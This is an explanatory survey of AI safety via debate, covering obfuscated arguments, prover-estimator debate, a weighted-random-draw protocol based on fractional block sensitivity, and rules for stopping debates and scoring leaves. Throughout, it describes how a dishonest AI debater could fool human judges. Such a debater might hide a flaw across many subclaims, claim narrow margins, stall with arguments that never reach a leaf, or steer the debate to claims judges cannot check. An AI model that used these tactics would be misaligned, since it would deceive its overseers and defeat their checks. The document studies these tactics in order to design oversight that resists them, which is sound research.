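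*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether the proponent can answer the kind of question the argument depends on. In the factoring debate, the opponent could multiply two large primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the proponent about the product. If the copy claims to know that no interval contains a factor, the opponent reveals the primes to prove the claim false. The primes are a trapdoor, a secret that makes a hard problem easy for whoever knows it.

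This works only if the opponent can create a problem with a known answer that the copy can't distinguish from the real one. For some problems, that is too hard. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles an input into an output that nobody knows how to reverse. If any output will do, the opponent can pick an input, compute its output and challenge the copy to find an input that gives it. But if the output has to meet a fixed target, the opponent can't plant an answer without first solving the hard problem. The copy can also answer "I don't know". To count this against the proponent, the judge would need a reason to think that the two problems were similarly hard, and nobody had found a useful way to make that precise.

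Another option is to restrict the kinds of argument that debaters may use. Judges could easily ban arguments that resemble the factoring trick, but Barnes and Christiano knew of no rule that would exclude their obfuscated physics arguments and keep the honest ones. One reader of the trapdoor proposal was more hopeful, because an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves, and it might be possible to show that this is hard in many subjects. Someone replied that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common, for example when a proponent offers the best plan it has found but suspects that more work would produce a better one. An opponent with more computing time can often win that debate by finding the better plan. More time helps much less in the factoring debate, because an opponent that has not found a factor has nothing to show the judge.

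One approach is to restrict debaters to robust arguments, which small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn. This excludes some sound arguments, but it does not require anyone to recognise a liar's style. Both the prover-estimator protocol and the later protocol of Li and colleagues take this approach by favouring robust arguments.

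## Can better selection rules work when the flaw cannot be found?

An opponent who cannot find the false subclaim may still know roughly how likely each one is to be false. In the debate about RSA-2048, suppose the proponent splits the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Under the older rules, the opponent has to pick an interval and will almost certainly pick a wrong one. If the opponent could instead say that each interval has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, it would tell the judge everything it knows.

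Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, rewards the opponent for answers like this. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which the opponent doesn't need to estimate anything. The opponent instead opens a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument.

### Putting a probability on every subclaim

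Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the proponent the prover and the opponent the estimator, because the opponent's only job is to estimate probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The proponent says whether the main claim is true, and the opponent gives the probability that it is. The proponent gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more the opponent agrees.
2. The proponent says whether the opponent's probability is too high, too low or about right, and decomposes the claim into subclaims.
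3. The opponent gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The agreed rule for combining subclaims turns these into a new probability for the larger claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the proponent named, the proponent gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the proponent loses. A proponent who said "about right" gets nothing.
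5. The proponent opens one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim. At the leaf, the judge's ruling replaces the new probability.

The opponent loses whatever the proponent gains. Suppose the opponent gives a 30% chance that a pull request works, and the proponent says this is too low. The proponent then offers a set of tests as subclaims, and the opponent's probabilities for them imply an 80% chance that it works. The opponent has contradicted itself by 50 percentage points in the direction the proponent predicted, so the proponent gains half of that round's stake. In practice, nobody has to calculate the 80%, because a trusted source of randomness marks each subclaim true or false according to the opponent's probabilities, and applying the rule to the result gives the same reward on average.

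The stakes increase by a fixed factor every round and are highest when the judge rules.

### Spreading the doubt

Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater has any idea which. The opponent gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The proponent has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it opens a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 of the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average.

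The opponent's probabilities must also be consistent with its view that the main claim is false. If the ten subclaims were independent, giving each a 90% probability would imply a 35% chance that all of them were true, so the protocol lets each probability depend on the earlier subclaims. The opponent gives the first subclaim a 90% chance, the second an 8/9 chance if the first is true, the third a 7/8 chance if the first two are true, and so on. If the first nine are all true, the tenth must be false, so its probability is zero. The chance that all ten are true is then also zero, although each one on its own still has a 90% chance of being true.

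If the proponent splits one of these subclaims into ten more, the opponent spreads the remaining 10% of doubt over those, giving each a 1% chance of being false. The opponent has then followed an obfuscated argument to its last level without finding the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a pull request that puts all of its logic into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it has bugs without being able to point to one, and whoever wrote it may not know where they are either.

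Real arguments are rarely this symmetrical, and the debaters may have hunches about some subclaims. The protocol's **soundness** guarantee covers these cases too. For any strategy the proponent uses, the opponent has a strategy that limits the proponent's average reward to roughly what it has earned by giving right answers. The opponent's probabilities only have to be good enough that the proponent cannot tell them apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that finding such probabilities takes only moderately more computation than the proponent uses.

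To construct the opponent's strategy, the proof starts with uninformative probabilities, finds a way the proponent could exploit them, corrects them to prevent that, and repeats. This takes few corrections, so the finished strategy is small. But nobody could build the strategy this way, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good opponent exists, and training has to find it some other way.

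The computation the opponent needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because it has to consider every combination of true and false answers. Each additional subclaim multiplies one part of that computation by about four. With ten subclaims, that part is about a million, so the method suits decompositions with few subclaims.

### What an honest proponent needs

The same tactic can defeat an honest proponent. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true, but the opponent says the main claim is certainly false. It can give the same probabilities as before, saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with its lie, and each is off by only 10 percentage points. One level further down, the error on each claim is only one point, so an error of 100 points on the main claim has become almost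 too small to punish.

Now suppose the claim is that a majority of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and that 66 of them in fact do. To deny the claim consistently, the opponent has to say that at least 17 of those 66 don't support the assumption. Even if it spreads that doubt evenly, it must set at least one paper's probability too low by at least 17/66, or about 26 percentage points. The honest proponent can open that subclaim and say the probability is too low.

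**Stability**, written ρ, measures this difference. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most some small amount, the larger claim's probability can be off by at most ρ times that amount. For the ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, and for the 66 papers it is just under 4. When ρ is low, the opponent cannot create a large error in the larger claim by making each subclaim only slightly wrong.

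The growing stakes compensate for the shrinking errors. Suppose ρ is 4 at each of six levels, and the stakes rise fourfold each round, from 1/4,096 in the first round to 1 at the judge's ruling. An opponent who completely denies a true claim can contradict itself immediately and lose 1/4,096, or stay consistent by making an error of at least a quarter in some subclaim. The honest proponent opens that subclaim, where the stake is four times as large, so the opponent still stands to lose at least 1/4,096. By the time the judge rules, the error may have fallen to 1/4,096, but the stake is 1. Lying saved the opponent only the proponent's starting reward, which is 1/16,384.

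This guarantees **completeness**, meaning that a proponent who knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument can secure a positive reward on average, whatever the opponent does. If the argument depended on ten necessary subclaims at every level, the opponent's error could shrink to one in a million by the end, and its penalty for lying would be smaller than the benefit.

Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest proponent gains nothing by using an unstable argument. An honest proponent, however, needs a stable one. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Developers who use the protocol where few arguments are stable should therefore expect it to reject many true claims, but not to accept false ones.

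### The corrected theorem

The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error, which came from its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who also co-wrote the 2026 revision, found and fixed it. The original definition considered only small errors in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. The new one considers small errors in each subclaim's marginal probability, meaning its probability on its own.

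An opponent can keep every marginal error small while making a large conditional error. For example, it gave the last of the ten necessary subclaims a marginal probability of 90%, but a probability of zero if the other nine were true.

The definitions also give very different results for majority votes. Suppose all 99 papers support the claim, and the opponent's probability for each may be off by 10 percentage points. If this limit applies to the conditional probabilities, the opponent has to treat the errors as nearly independent, and the chance that 50 of the 99 papers fail is negligible. If it applies only to the marginal probabilities, the opponent can claim a 19.8% chance that 50 papers chosen at random fail together. This keeps each paper's chance of failing at 10% while giving the main claim a 19.8% chance of being false.

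This makes it harder for an argument to count as stable. In their 2025 explanation, Brown-Cohen and Irving ask for arguments in which 90% confidence in every subclaim gives about 95% confidence in the main claim, so that errors shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. With the corrected measure, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose answer depends on the subclaims, and never much below 2 for a majority vote. Errors can therefore grow instead, and the theorem limits how fast.

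### Checking the margin, then drawing at random

The October 2026 protocol, which Chen, Li and Xun worked on with Brown-Cohen, uses the corrected measure directly. The proponent decomposes the claim and labels each subclaim true or false. The opponent checks how sensitive the larger claim is to errors in those labels. If the sensitivity exceeds a preset limit, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the proponent must defend its label. When the debate reaches a leaf, the proponent wins if its label matches the judge's ruling.

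Under the majority rule for papers, a proponent who falsely says that two-thirds support the claim has mislabelled at least one-sixth of all the papers, so a paper drawn from those two-thirds has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of being mislabelled. The sensitivity is the inverse of this minimum chance, so ρ = 4.

If the claimed majority is only 50 out of 99, a single mistake can change the result, and a random draw may have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it, so ρ = 50. The table covers the majorities in between and shows the average number of debates needed to catch one lie if the same margin applied at each of six levels.

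| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Labels that must be wrong if it is false | Chance of drawing a wrong one | ρ | Debates per catch, six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | About 16 billion |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | About 26,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | About 3,400 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 | About 580 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | About 60 |

The full tree would have more than 900 billion leaves in every row. A proponent can therefore make a false claim much harder to catch by claiming a narrow margin, and the limit on sensitivity exists to prevent this.

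### Calculating the weights

For rules other than a majority vote, the sensitivity comes from a measure called **fractional block sensitivity**. A block is a set of subclaims whose labels, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the answer to the larger claim. Each block is a possible hiding place for a lie. The measure is the largest total weight that can be spread over the blocks without putting more than 1 on any subclaim, counting every block that contains it. If *w*<sub>*B*</sub> is the weight on block *B*, this is a linear program:

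- maximise the sum of *w*<sub>*B*</sub> over all blocks
- with every *w*<sub>*B*</sub> at least 0
- and, for each subclaim *i*, the sum of *w*<sub>*B*</sub> over the blocks containing *i* at most 1

The opponent solves a companion problem, called the dual, which puts weights on the subclaims instead. If *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight on subclaim *i*, the problem is:

- minimise the sum of *t*<sub>*i*</sub> over all subclaims
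- with every *t*<sub>*i*</sub> at least 0
- and, for each block *B*, the sum of *t*<sub>*i*</sub> over the subclaims in *B* at least 1

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that the two problems always have the same optimal value. That value is ρ for the decomposition, and the opponent opens subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/ρ.

Suppose a historian claims a letter is genuine. Under the agreed rule, the paper must be old enough, and at least two of three other clues (handwriting, watermark and spelling) must fit. The historian says all four subclaims are true. If the letter is a forgery, either the paper is too new or at least two of the other clues don't fit. The smallest blocks are therefore the paper alone and each pair of the other clues.

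The best solution to the dual gives the paper a weight of 1 and the other clues a weight of ½ each, for a total of 2.5. The opponent opens each claim with probability proportional to its weight, so it opens the one about the paper 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. It therefore finds a lie 40% of the time, whether only the paper is wrong or two of the other clues are. A uniform draw would find a lie about the paper only 25% of the time.

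This also deals with padding. Subclaims that make no difference to the answer get a weight of zero, so adding them doesn't help the proponent. Adding trivial truths that the rule treats as necessary raises ρ, and the proponent loses if ρ goes over the limit.

The measure predates its use in debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, report that Tal introduced it independently of Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Both showed that it equals, up to a constant factor, Aaronson's earlier measure of how much of an untrusted proof a randomised checker has to read. Li and colleagues face the same problem with an argument instead of a proof.

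The opponent needs to understand the rule and the proponent's labels, but not the subject. It can calculate the 40% without knowing anything about old paper. The calculation can be difficult, since 99 subclaims have about 2<sup>99</sup> possible blocks. A majority vote has a simple formula, but a more irregular rule might not.

### Six levels down

This works at every level. If the proponent labels a claim wrongly, it must also label some of the subclaims wrongly. Reversing all the wrong labels would correct the answer, so the wrongly labelled subclaims form a block. Every block has a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together have a total weight of at most ρ, so the opponent opens a wrongly labelled subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies to that subclaim, so after *d* levels the debate has reached a false leaf with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

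With ρ = 4 and a depth of six, one debate has a one in 4<sup>6</sup>, or one in 4,096, chance of catching a lie, so about 12,300 debates would give a 95% chance. A uniform draw from a full tree of width 10, which has 10<sup>6</sup> leaves, would need three million. Li and colleagues show that a number of debates proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, makes the chance of missing a lie very small.

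In this model, one loss exposes a lie, because a proponent who is right about everything never loses. That would not hold with human judges, because the theorem assumes the judge's answer to each leaf question is fixed and correct. If a judge made random mistakes on 1% of leaves, an honest proponent would lose about 123 of the 12,300 debates. A dishonest one might lose only about three more, a difference impossible to distinguish from chance. The method needs either much more reliable judges or a lower ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If ρ were 2 and the depth three, a liar would lose at least one debate in eight, and a 1% error rate would matter much less.

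### Why no rule can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that this number of lookups is close to the minimum. Their proof combines an honest opponent and the judge into a single checker, which has access to the whole argument tree, can exchange unlimited messages with the proponent, and can look up the human judgement on any leaf. Even so, if every decomposition has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> lookups. For ρ = 4, a depth of six and 95% accuracy, that is about 3,700.

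Suppose the claim is true and the checker looks up *m* leaves. Many different sets of leaves would make the claim false if their answers were reversed, and at least one of these sets has a probability of at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> of containing any leaf the checker looks up. If the answers in that set were reversed, the claim would be false, but the checker would usually see no difference.

The lower bound applies to every tree, not just to one constructed to be difficult. It counts the opponent's lookups as well as people's, so it doesn't mean that people have to make 3,700 judgements. An opponent with a good model of human judgement could do most of the required searching and show a person only the leaf it found.

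The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn the answer to a leaf question is to ask it. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could identify the false half because he knew how many primes it contained without looking up every number. The bound doesn't apply to opponents who have that kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the proponent.

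Another way around the bound is to assume that the answers have structure. Chen and colleagues consider answers that follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at different points constrain each other. Their checker then needs only one lookup and no opponent. Any database can be extended into such a formula. They also hope for similar protocols for answers that a simple machine learning model could learn. Human judgement has no known formula of this kind, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it.

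### When every step matters

If a claim needs all of its *q* subclaims to be true, each subclaim is its own block, so ρ = *q*. With ten subclaims and six levels, ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is again a million, and the calculated weights are the same as those of a uniform draw.

This excludes a lot of ordinary reasoning. Every step has to be right in a mathematical proof, a chain of causes or a long calculation. The halving protocol produces only arguments of this kind, because a computation is correct only if both halves are. With two subclaims, ρ is 2 at each level, and over 20 halvings this multiplies to 2<sup>20</sup>, the full number of steps.

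The proponent needs only one stable argument for a true claim, so it may be able to replace an unstable argument with a stable one. In the pull-request example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a large set of tests instead of a line-by-line proof, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. They compare this to how scientists who combine many studies check what happens to their conclusion when they leave out each study in turn.

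More generally, they prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement. The construction takes a majority vote of the evidence, an idea von Neumann used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But a judge has to know that the evidence is independent, and the protocol cannot establish this through separate questions about each piece.

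Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change people's minds about obfuscated arguments. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol did not solve her original examples. It had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but that meant rejecting honest ones too. The stability requirement also rejects honest arguments in the factoring debate, because the honest side's proof that the primality test works can, like any proof, fail at a single step.

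She saw two grounds for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument if they look for one. A future protocol might also detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where any flaw would be. Mathematicians can often see at once that a proposed lemma is false, so they could be trusted with a long proof that the stability requirement would exclude.

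Jacob Pfau, replying to her, thought that people who already saw obfuscation as a threat only to honest arguments should be less surprised by the result, but that most others should change their views significantly. He proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking debaters whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. They would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

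### Average guarantees and guarantees for every question

The two protocols accept the same kinds of stable argument, but they offer different guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens a subclaim | The proponent | The opponent, by a weighted random draw |
| What the opponent must do | Give probabilities that the proponent cannot tell from the truth | Calculate weights from the rule and the labels |
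| Where lying fails to pay | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg, with the proponent moving first | Dominant strategies |

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. A proponent that lies often will earn less than an honest one, but the theorem allows it to profit from lies on a small share of questions. Li and colleagues have a worst-case guarantee: on every question, the chance of catching a lie is at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. The difference matters if a few answers are much more important than the rest.

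In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent's strategy depends on the proponent's, so it may stop working when training changes the proponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the opponent several times for each proponent update. When Guan and Hou trained small models this way, the models did not become truthful.

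A dominant strategy is one that works best whatever the other player does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent can use the same formula against every proponent, and an honest proponent with a stable argument has nothing to gain from adapting to the opponent. They expect this to make training more stable, though their paper contains no training experiments.

The protocols also differ when the proponent knows something the opponent doesn't. Suppose the proponent knows which of the ten subclaims is false, and the opponent gives each a 90% chance of being true. In prover-estimator debate, the proponent can open one of the nine true subclaims, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 of the stake every time. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge. If the proponent is a stronger or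 very different model, the guarantee fails. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the proponent has to label all the subclaims before the draw, so knowing where the flaw is doesn't help it keep the opponent away from the flaw.

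## When should the zooming stop?

Each further level of narrowing adds a risk that the debate will leave the branch that contains the flaw. Stopping early avoids that risk but leaves the judge with a larger claim, which may be impossible to check. The stopping rule also affects how the debaters argue, because both know how the debate can end.

### Confidence, resignation and concession

Irving and colleagues reject the most natural rule, which is to stop once the judge feels able to decide, because each new fact in their vacation debate reverses the judge's view. Bali's warmth puts it ahead of Alaska, the passport problem puts Alaska ahead, and the expedited passport service puts Bali ahead again. The judge could have felt sure at any point, because people cannot allow for a fact they have forgotten or never knew. Under this rule, a debater would do best to open with whatever convinces the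 judge fastest, before the other side can answer. Some of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after a single round.

The 2018 game ends instead when a debater resigns. The debaters know the subject better than the judge does, so they can better tell whether an answer exists. But resigning means losing, and a debater with even a 1% chance of a comeback does better by continuing, so the game also needs a limit on the number of statements.

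Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate to find out whether the limit is long enough. If each new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, debate is not working. A steady opinion is less informative, since the judge may have settled on the wrong answer.

The physics debates of Barnes and colleagues can end before the depth limit if the debaters have conceded every objection, and a debater who concedes can still expect to win. In Barnes and Christiano's revision, a debater who continues loses a small part of their score, and the debate ends when neither side is willing to accept that loss.

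### How many rounds does an argument need?

Halving a computation of *T* steps takes log<sub>2</sub> *T* rounds to reach a single step. Splitting it into *q* parts each time takes log<sub>2</sub> *T* ÷ log<sub>2</sub> *q* rounds, so wider splits need fewer rounds but give the judge more to read in each. For a computation of 2<sup>20</sup> steps, about a million, the choices include:

| Parts per split | Rounds | Subclaims in total |
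|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 |

Splitting into four parts takes half as many rounds as halving, with the same total number of subclaims. In the physics debates, four was also the most subclaims an argument could contain. At about 1,000 characters per round, ten rounds would come to roughly 1,600 words. A five-round debate with as many possible leaves would be half as long, but each argument would have to fit 16 subclaims into 250 characters, or about 15 characters each. With four subclaims per argument, five rounds could lead to only 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 different leaves.

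Some questions that sound simple need many rounds. Irving and colleagues give the example of finding the mean of a large data set. A debater who disputes the answer has to dispute the mean of some part of the data, then of a smaller part, until a single item is left. The number of rounds therefore grows at least logarithmically with the size of the data set.

Arguments in ordinary language have no known depth. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument about icebergs, they had more than 20 claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Going deeper also doesn't always make the judge's task easier. In their partial arguments, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

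### When the limit comes first

If the flaw lies deeper than the limit, the judge has to rule on a claim that still contains many smaller ones. Suppose the debaters counting the primes among 2<sup>60</sup> numbers have to stop after 20 halvings. The judge then sees two counts for a range of 2<sup>40</sup> numbers, about a trillion, and the counts may differ by only one. A dishonest proponent only has to keep the debate from reaching a range small enough to expose the false count.

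When debaters know which round is last, the judge also has less reason to trust an unproven subclaim the closer it comes to the end. A subclaim offered in the last round only has to look right to the judge, because no later round will examine it. One offered a round earlier has to survive just one round of scrutiny.

Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to say that a question is too hard to settle in the time available. They write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." The judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater shows that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could avoid every difficult question by claiming not to know.

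In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks could be weighed against some advantage of Alaska.

Debaters arguing about a board game can play it out to test a claim that the question is too deep to resolve. Suppose a debate about the best move allows only 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take too long to resolve. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was not too deep. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her claim, at least if Bob played well, since a weak player might miss a quick win.

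### Two small games

Irving and colleagues illustrate justified ignorance with two game trees. Alice moves first and wants a high score, while Bob moves second and wants a low one. Each can go left or right. If Alice goes right and Bob goes left, Alice moves again and chooses between scores of 5 and 1. The games differ only in the score when both players go right.

| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Score in the first game | Score in the second game |
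|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 7 | 7 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Left | Alice chooses 5 or 1 | Alice chooses 5 or 1 |
| Right | Right | 4 | 10 |

Bob claims that he can keep the score to 4 or less, and the debate allows only two moves. In the first game, he can prove it. If Alice goes left, he goes right and the score is 2. If she goes right, he goes right too and the score is 4. The game has a third move, but Bob never has to let play reach it, so Alice cannot use it to argue that the question is too deep.

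In the second game, Alice goes right. If Bob also goes right, the score is 10, which refutes his own claim. So he has to go left, and the debate ends before Alice can choose again. She would choose 5, so Bob's claim is false, but two moves are not enough to show that. Alice can show only that the answer depends on a third move, and the judge should reward this admission of ignorance.

Alice therefore needs to do more than point out that some line of play is very long. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, though researchers have constructed artificial ones with more than 10<sup>47</sup>. Those games exist in the tree but do not affect who wins when both players play well.

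The reward for admitting ignorance has to be balanced. If it is too easy to earn, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and debate becomes useless. Developers would notice this, but they might miss the opposite problem, in which Alice should admit ignorance but gives a confident answer, and Bob cannot win by pointing this out.

### What should the judge infer from silence?

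When a debate ends before the depth limit, the judge has to interpret what the debaters chose not to dispute. Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat each conceded objection as probably valid, and to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious objection that the judges would probably have accepted. These instructions did not apply at the depth limit, where a debater may have stayed silent because there were no rounds left.

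The doubts about the instructions came from the debaters' incentives. If a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning, they benefit from raising any objection with a more than 10% chance of succeeding, and the honest debater may do best to concede that objection even if it is probably wrong.

The inference to draw from a concession depends on the honest debater's chance of winning after making it. Suppose the judge would accept an objection with probability *a*, and the debater would win with probability *w* after conceding it. The debater would win with probability 1 − *a* by challenging the objection, so conceding is better when *a* is greater than 1 − *w*. If *w* is 88%, a concession shows only that the objection had more than a 12% chance of success. If *w* is 20%, it shows that the chance was above 80%. The instruction to assume that a conceded objection was "more likely than not"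 to succeed therefore fits only when *w* is 50%. The assumption is too strong when *w* is higher and too weak when it is lower.

What a debater's silence suggests also depends on their chance of winning. A debater with a 10% chance has reason to try even a weak objection, so leaving a claim alone suggests they found no objection worth trying. A debater who is almost certain to win has little reason to object to anything. Either might also be silent because they had no room left for objections.

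The judge cannot look up the right correction, because *w* depends on how the judge interprets concessions. If judges treat a concession as a sign of serious error, conceding hurts debaters, so they concede only the strongest objections and concessions really do indicate serious error. If judges treat concessions lightly, debaters also concede weak objections, which makes the lenient interpretation accurate. Barnes and colleagues had not worked out which interpretation the judge should use.

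### Can a liar always answer back?

When a debater doesn't answer an argument, the silence is evidence for that argument only if a bad argument would have drawn a good reply. Abram Demski examines this assumption in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones, and Demski looks for a justification for debate that doesn't depend on it.

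Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would badly violate people's values, someone could explain to them why. Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a "defeater", and assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. The assumption has some appeal because it is hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it. But one reader pointed out that the judge has to see that an explanation applies to the argument in question, as well as understand it.

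In Demski's proposed game, the debaters take turns answering each other, and the debate can end at random after any turn. The judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive answer, and the debater whose statement it defeats loses two. A debater who concedes loses no points.

Suppose someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other answers that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second concedes, and both finish with a score of minus one.

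The two-point penalty makes conceding better than lying. Suppose a beaten debater could gain a point with a lie, and the other debater would expose it unless the debate ended first, which has a 10% chance of happening. With a one-point penalty, the debater would lose 0.9 points on average for lying, less than the point gained, so lying would still be worthwhile. With a two-point penalty, the average loss is 1.8 points, so the debater should concede.

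This works only if an exposed liar eventually runs out of answers. If every statement has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last wins, and a debater who would otherwise lose can get roughly even odds by continuing. Another reader imagined replies that each take twice as long as the one before. If the first took ten minutes, the tenth would take more than 85 hours.

Rohin Shah, replying to Demski, argued that if every honest argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium. Honest arguments differ from dishonest ones in the game only because at least some honest arguments have no convincing reply. Without that difference, the rules give debaters no way to tell the two apart. The two-point penalty could even protect a liar, because a debater who exposed the lie might lose two points to another lie and would be safer staying silent.

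Demski largely accepted this and conceded that the case for the scoring rule was weak. He still thought good replies might be easier to find than misleading ones during training, even if both always exist. That would help honest debaters, but whether it is true depends on how training works, and he expected it to be hard to establish.

A liar can also keep a debate going with an argument that never reaches a leaf. In an example from Demski, one debater says that 2 + 2 is 4 and the other says it is 5. The judge can count up and down by one but cannot add. The honest debater can replace 2 + 2 with 1 + 3, then with 0 + 4, which the judge can settle. The dishonest debater says that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, and that 2 + 3 is 6 because 2 + 4 is 7. After 50 such steps, they are arguing about whether 2 + 52 is 55, and the judge is no closer to being able to check the claim. The honest debater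 can ask how long the argument will be, but the dishonest one can name a number far beyond the limit.

Shah suggested making the debate explore both sides' arguments, which would take twice as much work but would stop the liar from keeping the debate on the endless argument. Barnes told Demski that an answer whose argument reaches its leaves within the limit will beat one whose argument does not. She acknowledged that this doesn't help when the debaters know something they cannot justify to a human within the limit. In that case, they have no incentive to be honest about it.

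## Who wins if the judge still cannot check the last claim?

A debate can narrow to a single subclaim that the judge still cannot decide. The protocol then needs another rule for choosing the winner, and debaters who know that rule will steer towards subclaims where it favours them.

### Why a leaf can stay out of reach

Sometimes the judge needs expertise to check the last claim. In one physics debate run by Barnes and colleagues, Barnes argued both sides of whether two pipes squirt water equally far. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to claim that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not find the flaw in the argument. A judge who knows less physics than the debaters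 is very unlikely to be able to tell whether the principle applies.

Other leaves depend on context the judge doesn't see. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out that if judges see only leaves, a debater can define a term differently in different subclaims without any judge noticing.

The evidence may also be unavailable. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Missing evidence can also make an honest debater lose. In a partial honest argument about icebergs, Barnes and Christiano marked one claim that the honest side would probably lose because the argument's author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it.

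The last claim can also be a matter of degree. For example, two careful judges may agree on every fact about a study but disagree about whether its flaw is serious enough to discard the study.

### Five possible verdicts

The table shows a dishonest debater's payoff at a leaf where the judge has no idea who is right. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Verdict at the leaf | Dishonest proponent | Dishonest opponent |
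|---|---|---|
| The proponent loses | 0 | 1 |
| The opponent loses | 1 | 0 |
| A draw | ½ | ½ |
| The judge's best guess | Depends on the judge's leanings | Depends on the judge's leanings |
| A graded score | About ½ | About ½ |

If the proponent has to prove the last claim, it loses when the judge can't check that claim, so a false answer can't win by relying on something obscure. But a dishonest opponent who chooses which subclaims to dispute can defeat a sound argument by steering the debate to one the judge can't check. Over many debates, honest proponents would learn to avoid answers that depend on expertise the judge lacks, which are the answers people most need help with.

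If the opponent has to refute the last claim, a dishonest proponent can put the false part of an argument where the judge can't check it. The 2020 rules tended to place this burden on the opponent, because Barnes and colleagues treated an argument as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater can exploit this rule with an obfuscated argument.

A draw helps whichever debater expects to lose. If a draw counts as half a win, a liar with a 10% chance of winning does much better by drawing. Barnes and colleagues worried that such a debater would delay or create confusion to get a draw. Drawn debates would also provide no training signal about which answer was better.

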